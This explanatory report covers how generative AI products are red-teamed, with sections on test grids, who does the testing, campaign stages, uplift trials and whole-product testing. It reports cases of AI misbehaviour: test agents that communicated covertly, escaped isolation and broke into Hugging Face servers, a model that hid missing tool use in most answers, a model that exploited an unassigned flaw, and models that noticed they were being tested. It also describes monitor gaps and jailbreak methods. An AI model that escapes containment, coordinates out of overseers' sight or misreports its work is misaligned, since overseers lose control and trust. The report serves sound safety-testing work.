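A ranking covers only the scenarios that somebody has written. To look for missing ones, testers can draw a grid with actors down the side and harms along the top, then enter the number of tests planned for each combination. A grid for the image editor might look like this:

| Actor | Sexual images of adults | Sexual images of children | Fake evidence of a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
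| Former partner | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Extortionist | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Pupil playing a joke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowd copying a trend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good-faith user | 20 | 10 | Ruled out |

None of the plan's 145 tests involves the pupil or the crowd. The testers can now add tests for them, or write down why a combination doesn't need testing. They should mark combinations they have ruled out differently from those with zero tests, because a zero may only mean that nobody has thought about the combination.

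The grid grows quickly as testers add detail. Five actors, three harms, three ways of reaching the editor and four languages make 180 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair, such as each actor in each language, which here takes 20 well-chosen tests. But those 20 tests can include at most 20 of the 45 combinations of actor, harm and way of reaching the editor. The abuse of Grok was one such three-way combination, in which ordinary users made sexual images through an account that published them. Testers should therefore test the most worrying combinations in full and cover only pairs among the rest.

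### What scenarios miss

Tests based on a fixed list of forbidden words are easy to write but easy to evade. Before the scandal, some of xAI's filters checked for particular words, and the companies say users got round the safeguards with words that seemed innocent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that users were still using indirect descriptions instead of explicit terms months later, although researchers quoted there said newer filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. If the testers' list resembles the filter's, the product can pass every test and still grant the same request in other words. Grading the picture is safer than grading the request. xAI has since started developing a filter that considers the context of a request.

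Testers also overlook harms they don't know about. In some communities, a picture of a woman without her headscarf could do as much damage as a fake nude, but a failure condition based on nudity would miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training that followed the models' initial training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This may not hold for languages with less training data, and translating an English test doesn't reveal what people elsewhere consider harmful. Specialist subjects cause a similar problem. Microsoft's team found that AI graders could recognise hate speech but were less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team needed human experts.

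A grid can't include harms that nobody has imagined, and tests based on known harms are little help in finding them. MegaSyn's makers had worked on nerve poisons without considering that their program could design them. Some of the schedule should therefore go to exploring without a script. Indicator's guide describes doing this after trying a prepared set of requests, then sorting the successes into general types of failure and using those types to design a more focused attack. An accidental discovery can then become a new row or column in the grid.

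### Learning from incidents and observed use

Incident reports give testers scenarios they failed to think of. In August 2025, PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* reported that Grok Imagine was already causing alarm. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* described nude or suggestive videos of celebrities. Neither report described the button for editing strangers' photographs that arrived four months later, but a tester could have adapted the celebrity scenario to it by replacing the celebrity with a private person.

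The reports also gave some indication of how common this misuse might be. eWeek cites Musk as saying that users made more than 34 million images within two days of the launch. Even if only one in 1,000 had been a sexual image of a real person, users would have made more than 34,000 of them in those two days.

Developers can also build tests from their own records. OpenAI's main safety tests for Astra use conversations based on real ones in which earlier models had not responded well. OpenAI wrote these tests because models had begun to score too highly on an older set for it to show much progress. For the monitors that screen for dangerous biology and hacking requests, OpenAI combines difficult cases from real use with cases from its investigators, then adds invented examples of behaviour it hasn't yet seen. Its testers also rerun old jailbreaks and try systematic variations on them, since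 a fix may stop only the exact version that someone reported.

A developer can learn only from the misuse it detects. By 6 March 2026, X Corp. had removed 126 posts containing sexual images of children or non-consenting adults in response to reports from Canadian users. xAI could not reliably produce a similar count for the standalone Grok app. Testers who relied on these records would have learned a little about the images reported on X, but almost nothing about images made in the app and kept private or shared elsewhere.

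A company may document a risk well and still add no new tests or safeguards for it. A recent case about scam advertisements is an example, though it doesn't involve testing an AI product. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and this risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports. Yet in the European Commission's preliminary view, Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. Meta can still contest the findings.

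## Who does the testing and what power they have

Two people told the Washington Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management about sexual images before the Grok scandal. A tester's warning achieves little if managers can ignore it and nobody outside the company hears about it. Whether a warning leads to change depends partly on who employs the tester, what the company lets them see, and who they can tell.

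### Five arrangements

The testers can be the team that built the product, a separate internal red team, outside experts under contract, a government institute, or outside assessors who work inside the company. The table shows typical arrangements, since terms vary between companies.

| Testers | Knowledge of the product | Independence | Access | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
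| Product team | Highest | Lowest | Complete | Can test a change the same day | Almost none |
| Internal red team | High | Some, if product managers don't control it | Nearly complete | Fast | The employer decides |
| Contracted experts | Low at first, but they know their own subject well | More, though the company picks and pays them | Whatever the company provides | Slower, because they need recruiting and briefing | Depends on the contract |
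| Government institute | Low at first | High, since the company doesn't employ it | Whatever the company grants or the law requires | Slower | High, except for secrets |
| Assessors inside the company | Grows with time | Some, but the company can usually end the arrangement | Close to an employee's | Fast once they have settled in | Substantial, subject to redactions |

A product team knows its product's weak parts because it built them. But it also has a launch date to meet, and people who have spent months building an image editor may struggle to see how someone could use it for blackmail. A separate red team has more distance from the product. Microsoft's red team, for example, leaves fixes to the product teams, so finding more flaws doesn't give it more repair work.

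Outside experts depend on what the company shows them. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR had API access, which let its programs send requests to the model, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it needed more hard tasks, so deeper access might not have solved this.

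A government institute can combine specialist staff with independence from the company. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. Their detailed technical report is a good, though old, example of openness, but they published it four weeks after the model came out, too late for readers to consider the details before the launch.

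### How OpenAI recruits and briefs outside experts

Ahmad and colleagues report that, as of 2024, OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas for external red teamers to test, because they have seen the early results and expect the model to have improved in certain areas. Ideally, each area comes with some starting questions about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the list.

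OpenAI chooses testers according to the areas it wants to test. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. The testers can be academic groups, specialist companies, or individuals who know a subject or have experience attacking systems. The best mix may also depend on the testers' education, age, gender, location and languages.

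OpenAI chooses the version of the model to suit the purpose of the test. Findings from an early version without safeguards may be obsolete once the company improves the model and adds protections.

The interface testers use affects what they find. An API lets them send many requests automatically, while the product's own interface shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used platforms where testers see several responses side by side and answer set questions about them. These platforms produce more structured data, but testers can explore more freely in an interface like ChatGPT's.

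The instructions may describe the product, its safeguards, the risks to concentrate on and how to record results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore as they choose. For a more structured test, it can give testers the subjects, the threat models and the format for their findings.

Testers usually record the request and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they must decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Outside testers can therefore report a new kind of harm, but OpenAI decides whether it counts as a failure.

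A good record of what testers tried remains useful after they leave. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its defences against misleading pictures, self-harm imagery and sexually explicit content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests using some of the testers' requests as examples, and turned the larger set into automated tests.

Ahmad and colleagues give convincing examples of problems that outsiders found. They don't compare ways of running a campaign, so there is little evidence that one interface or set of instructions works better than another.

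### What testers in China described

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm or did closely related work. They recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They excluded two people who tested AI for textile manufacturing, because that work dealt with substandard cloth, not harm to users. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

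Of the 17 participants, five were internal red teamers and three were engineers who doubled as red teamers. Two worked for outside testing firms and five were university researchers. The other two were a product manager and an outside expert on risk and crisis management. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women.

Testing usually came late. Ren and colleagues count 11 participants whose red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four for whom it started just before release. A serious finding at that stage can require expensive changes and delay the launch, so managers have a reason to resist it.

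In these exercises, a red team attacks the product and a *blue team* defends it, and some managers wanted the blue team to win. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another red team, working on weather-prediction software, got into the system and paused sensors connected to it. The leadership first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

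Other participants tested mainly for compliance with a list. The outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce the terms. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. Such tests have the same weakness as xAI's word filters. A tester at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, because being the safest would spoil the customer's experience and regulators would focus only on the worst.

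Testers could also know the developers too well. One participant said that red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in the training, which leads them to attack where the model is already defended. The outside expert's manager asked for new ideas, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. Old attacks were still worth trying, because a fix can be too narrow.

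Most teams were small. Ten of the 13 participants with a stated team size belonged to teams of ten or fewer, although one team had 50 people. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The work was often distressing, particularly when testers had to label violent or pornographic pictures and videos. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so testers relied on one another or kept quiet. One of the two women in the study said that her team had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Her managers believed that the work harmed the men, and that women were less likely to quit. However, a company developing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up with distressed users who helped test it.

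The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often. The 17 people were found through contacts and don't represent the industry, and some of them may have described the same employer. Some counts cover only 15 people. The managers who allegedly wanted the defenders to win had no chance to respond. Chinese rules on online content probably shaped much of the keyword lists, so the lists are a poor guide to companies elsewhere.

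The finding about late testing is more likely to apply widely, because a finished product and a fixed launch date cause the same difficulty in any country. OpenAI employees complained of similar pressure before the launch of GPT-4o. The findings on automation are probably out of date. Eleven of 15 testers hoped automated tools would help but didn't rely on the ones available, whereas OpenAI now routinely tests with attacker programs.

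### The case for starting earlier

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when findings are easier to act on. A tester who doubted that Grok should post edited pictures publicly would have had a better chance of changing the design before anyone built the feature. The argument is sensible, but the study didn't compare products tested early with products tested late.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but it comes too late to address these earlier risks. METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for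 dangerous ones before many employees use it.

This argument gained force in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that outsiders can't examine those procedures by testing only the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring.

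METR and Apollo both stand to gain work and influence if companies let outside testers in earlier. Their case for earlier access is also stronger for theft and runaway models than for ordinary misuse. A scammer outside the company normally can't use a chatbot before its release, and METR accepts that focusing on pre-release testing makes sense where most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. It considers such testing probably necessary but not sufficient.

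Early testing can't replace late testing, because the filters and account rules may not exist yet. The image editor's developer could decide early whether the tool should have a publish button, then check shortly before launch whether the finished filters block sexual images.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Apollo proposes embedding outside assessors in the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic began doing this with METR in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

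Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let independent evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has started talks with Hugging Face.

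Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. The arrangement therefore relies on Anthropic to apply its own rules narrowly.

METR's earlier terms gave it less formal power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

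METR then had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

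Deeper access can thus make a report harder for readers to check, because the assessors learn more secrets, though their judgement may still be better informed. But sharing private information does not always require such heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

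A month before Anthropic announced the terms, the critic SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR's employees had to be as independent as auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

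METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, it found that a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This counts against the fear that METR will approve whatever it sees, though personal ties could still soften its judgements in ways readers would not notice. METR may also be able to hire more people, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

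Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Government bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to return the next year. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer the objection much better than a company's promise.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how AI models work. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

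Both limits matter for misuse. An agreed scope can leave out the dangerous part of a product. For example, xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. A delay can mean customers learn of a problem only after they start using the product, even if the company heard about it in time.

Good access also doesn't guarantee a good test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reviewers need repeatable methods and expertise suited to the system. Testers who examine an agent's model without the surrounding software may misjudge the agent, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

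METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly been about the behaviour of the AI itself and the speed of AI research, so it provides little evidence of how well embedded assessors would find fraud or sexual deepfakes. They would need different expertise for that, and probably access to records of how customers use the product.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Internal testers depend on how the company organises its teams. OpenAI's preparedness team, which had one week to test GPT-4o in 2024, assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

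According to the newspaper's account, which Constantin (2026) relays in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture.

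OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two sides agree that different senior staff are responsible for different subjects, but disagree about whether they still form a preparedness team. OpenAI's answer partly addresses Constantin's objection, because one person oversees all the subjects and can notice a danger that spans two of them. But a single manager can't do as much as a team that works across subjects every day. Neither account shows whether testing got better or worse after the change.

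### Reporting lines and the power to delay

A tester who reports to a product's manager has to give bad news to the person with the most to lose from a late launch. Reporting to a head of safety instead avoids this, although the conflict can return if both managers report to the same chief executive. The accounts from China support the idea that pressure from superiors can weaken testing, but the study did not compare different reporting lines.

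Testers would have more power if they could delay a launch themselves. EconoTimes lists rights to look and to publish among METR's terms at Anthropic, but no right to delay. A company could give its internal testers a limited power to delay, such as a three-day hold while a senior manager answers a serious finding in writing. The company's leaders would still make the final decision.

The evidence for giving testers a right to delay a release comes mostly from cases where they lacked one. The team that broke into the weather software could not make anyone fix the flaw and had to stop. The flattering version of GPT-4o launched even though some expert testers felt uneasy about it. A right to delay might have helped the weather software team more, because the GPT-4o testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

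Giving testers the right to stop a launch could also backfire, because managers would have a stronger reason to influence what testers write or to replace them. Testers would need some protection from those managers, which is easier to arrange if they work for an outside organisation with other sources of income.

### Secrecy, pay and care for testers

Secrecy agreements are useful because testers may see an unreleased product or discover a jailbreak that criminals could copy. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its answers. Those researchers also work on a private copy of METR's software. METR disclosed in 2026 that someone had stolen a key it used to access public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

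A company can also use the same rules to hide bad news that isn't security-sensitive. It helps if testers have the right to say that the company removed something and whether it mattered, as METR did in its October assessment. Without that statement, readers might have assumed they were seeing METR's best evidence.

Outside testers also see products before their competitors do. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can give them an unfair advantage in research or business. A secrecy agreement can stop testers from sharing what they learned, but they may still draw on it in their own work.

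There is little evidence on how pay affects testing. Ahmad and colleagues call for fair compensation but give no rates. The form of payment could matter as much as the amount. A tester paid $200 for each accepted finding would earn $4,000 for 20 easy ones found in a day, but only $200 for a serious flaw that took a week to find. Paying by the day would remove the reason to chase easy findings, but it wouldn't reward persistence. A developer could pay by the day and add a bonus for severe flaws, as long as someone other than the product's manager judges severity.

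Evidence of psychological strain is stronger, since the testers in China described it first-hand. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can harm people psychologically and make them less productive, and that members of marginalised groups are at particular risk. They recommend mental health support and informed consent. Neither Ahmad's team nor Ren's tested which measures work.

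Automation could spare people some of the worst material, but someone has to label examples before a program can learn to recognise them. One researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed called this a chicken-and-egg problem. A developer can still limit how long each person spends labelling and let people refuse particular kinds of material. If the most experienced testers leave because the work is unbearable, the company also loses what they know about its product.

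## How a test campaign is run

In a test campaign, testers try a list of scenarios on one version of a product and produce findings that the developer can reproduce and act on. Suppose the testers of the shop's customer-service assistant have two weeks to find out whether a fraudster could get money out of it.

### The stages of a campaign

The testers begin by writing down exactly what they are testing: the model, its system prompt, its tools, the filters and account rules around it, and the settings of each. If the developer changes the system prompt after a week, the first week's results are for an older version of the product. Mistakes in the set-up can also make results wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

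The next step is to set rules for which systems the testers may attack, what they must never produce, where they store dangerous answers, and who can stop the test. If a shop is testing its AI assistant, for example, the testers may attack the assistant but not the bank that handles the shop's payments.

The *test environment* is everything the product works with during the test. The shop needs a copy of its order system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out that agents need far more, such as artificial websites and simulated network traffic. They want testers to report the difference if the copy is much simpler than the internet the agent will use.

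A carelessly built test environment can also reveal clues to the answer. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting included "single_true".

The testers then run each scenario many times, since one refusal doesn't show that the product will refuse consistently. They start a new conversation and reset the order system before each run, because a refund paid in one run could change the result of the next. They also include honest requests to check whether the product wrongly refuses them.

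Testers save the whole conversation from each attempt, along with every action the assistant took and every filter decision, because the assistant's own account of its work isn't enough. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable, the model did not disclose this in 77.8% of its final answers.

Testers judge an attempt by comparing its record with the scenario's failure condition. A program can check whether the assistant paid out money without a matching order, but a person or a second model has to judge less clear-cut questions. Testers also need to check apparent successes. In one hacking test, Astra could not exploit the software flaw it had been given, so it got in by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score on that set of tests.

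Finally, the testers hand over their findings in a form that lets the product team make each failure happen again. A finding about the shop's assistant might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2 with fraud filter 1.7 |
| Scenario | A fraudster claims a refund for a lamp they never bought |
| Evidence | The saved conversation and a log of the assistant's actions |
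| Result | The assistant paid $60 without looking up an order |
| Repeats | It did so in 7 of 20 runs |
| Honest requests | Real customers got their refunds in 20 of 20 runs |
| Severity | High, because a program could repeat the fraud all day |

Someone who didn't find the flaw should reproduce it from the tester's record of the attack before the product team starts fixing it. The four outside firms that looked for jailbreaks in Astra sent OpenAI complete records of their attacks so that others could reproduce them. After a fix, the testers run the attack again.

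### Two questions, two set-ups

A *capability test* measures what the model could do for a bad actor if it had no safeguards. A *safeguard test* measures whether the safeguards would stop that actor. Using the result of one test in place of the other can be badly misleading.

In a capability test, the tester removes obstacles to the model's performance, so the best subject is often a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training, with the filters off, strong tools and plenty of time. For a safeguard test, the tester needs the product as it will ship, with every filter and account rule working. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra to measure its biological skills, and versions with safeguards to measure what they would refuse.

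A developer that reads a safeguard result as a capability result can underestimate what its model is able to do. OpenAI has a set of 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two. A developer that took 63% as the model's ability might decide that the product needed no special filters, and anyone with a working jailbreak would then get the help that the model had refused to give in testing.

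Testing a product without its safeguards makes it look more dangerous than it is. Astra's successful attack on a widely used browser shows what someone who stole the model might do with it. Ordinary customers face refusals, filters and the risk of a ban, and under those safeguards Astra rarely even proves that a flaw can be exploited. A developer that judged the product by the browser test alone might withhold something that most people could use safely.

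A helpful-only model doesn't always score highest. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher score. Even that score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools or more time might raise it.

Testers need both kinds of test to judge how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI first tries each jailbreak meant to get help with hacking on a small set of tasks, then runs the full set if the jailbreak gets the model to give forbidden help.

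### Four ways to test

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | People who know the subject or how to attack systems | New kinds of attack, with a judgement of how serious they are | Skilled people's time | They can follow only a few leads |
| Automated attackers | An attacker program, a goal and a way to grade answers | Thousands of graded attempts | Computing | They may miss harms that the program or its grader can't recognise |
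| Regression tests | Records of old attacks | A list of old attacks that work again | Low, once the records exist | They can't find new attacks |
| Uplift trials | Two groups of people, one of them with the product | The difference in what the groups achieve | Months of work, and sometimes a laboratory | The product may be out of date when the results arrive |

Expert testers do better when they can see why an attack failed. The four outside firms could see which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each attempt, and OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. A real attacker would have none of this information. By OpenAI's criteria, the four firms found nothing, which is more reassuring than it would be if they hadn't been able to see what blocked their attempts.

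For the browser test, OpenAI barred its experts from suggesting ideas to Astra, because a hint would have made it impossible to tell whether the test was measuring Astra's skill or theirs. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. In a second assessment of this kind, it found previously unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and took control of the system within 12 hours. These assessments show that Astra can carry out such attacks, but they covered too few targets to show how often it would succeed. They may also understate what a skilled attacker could achieve with Astra, since the attacker could guide it.

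*Automated attackers* repeatedly write an attack, send it and use the response to write a better one. OpenAI used one called GPT-Red to rewrite malicious emails in this way when it tested dots, an agent product that it launched on 29 September 2026. All 2,638 attempts to make the agent leak data or misdirect money failed. But human testers, who posed as colleagues and worked through several channels at once, found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the agent's instructions and retested some of the scenarios.

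This kind of search can be expensive. One part of the automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours on specialised chips, not counting the computing for the attacker programs. If an hour cost $2, that part alone would have cost $400,000.

A held-out program wrote half of OpenAI's fixed set of requests. OpenAI also tested Astra against held-out attackers that could adapt over a long conversation and were very different from the ones used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models, which suggests it had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks.

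OpenAI's *regression tests*, which rerun old attacks, found no serious problem in Astra, and variations on old hacking jailbreaks also failed. A developer that had run only these low-effort tests would have released Astra without knowing about the new jailbreaks that OpenAI's other searches found.

### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

Expert testers, automated attackers and regression tests can't measure uplift. That takes a trial with human participants.

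*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a type of virus that carries gene therapies. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

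Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap that large in their favour would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

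So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

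The models ran without safety classifiers, so the study was closer to a capability test than a safeguard test. But the participants may not have made full use of the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The YouTube rating makes sense for work such as judging whether cells look healthy, which is easier to learn by watching.

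A study of work done entirely on computers had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better, so the novices weren't using them well. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and not all of them were randomly assigned to a condition. The two results are still compatible, because in mid-2025 AI could help a beginner answer difficult biology questions much more than it could help them do the work by hand.

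A high score on written questions does not prove uplift in a laboratory. OpenAI's Astra model exceeded the warning level on three of four written tests, so OpenAI applies its stricter biological safeguards, but it says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

Trials would be more informative if they measured more than final success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in the procedure and observing how people use the AI. In Hong's trial, the record of individual steps showed progress that the number of finishers did not show.

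Readers also need to check how a study defines "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations use the word for any improvement in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. A model can be much better than the previous version without helping a beginner do anything they couldn't already do.

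Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI released Astra within another seven months. Because trials are slow, a developer has to use old ones to interpret quicker tests of new models.

### Testing the whole product

With the product's filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of a set of adversarial requests about high-risk biology. Customers would also have had to get past the filters, so far fewer than 94% of these requests might have succeeded in the finished product.

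Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together. If a model's refusals and a filter each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated. When both miss the same attacks, the filter adds nothing and 10% still get through. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters to make such overlap less likely.

Agents need this kind of testing most, because harmless steps can combine to cause harm. An agent might be allowed to save a sensitive picture and to send email, yet do serious damage by emailing the picture to the wrong person. Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent had a one in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps were independent, it would do something harmful in about 39% of 500-step tasks.

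The software and instructions around a model can change its behaviour a lot. In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted result, such as an unapproved purchase, 18.8% of the time. Adding the product's usual instructions about when to ask the user for permission cut this to 8.0%. With the same instructions, Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and nobody could have predicted either change from tests of the bare models.

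OpenAI tested Astra again inside dots, which has its own computer and browser and keeps working while the user is away. In one new test, OpenAI changed what the agent was allowed to do partway through a task. The agent behaved properly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed its permissions. In the other four, the limits were somewhat ambiguous.

Safeguards can also differ between ways of accessing the same product, as they did with Grok. One of OpenAI's monitors looks for agents that overstep their instructions, and in some settings it can pause them. It doesn't cover one of the interfaces software developers use to access Astra. On another, it can raise an alert but can't always connect separate requests or stop the work. A tester who used only ChatGPT would miss these gaps.

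### When tests reached real systems

Capability tests are run with safeguards removed, so the version under test can be the most dangerous one a developer runs. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during such tests.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had begun using this service in May to leave notes for one another, and then to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant, so they rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

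By 8 July, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. They began searching other companies' systems for help with the exercises, and on 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's security alerts flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and a day later the company connected it to the break-in.

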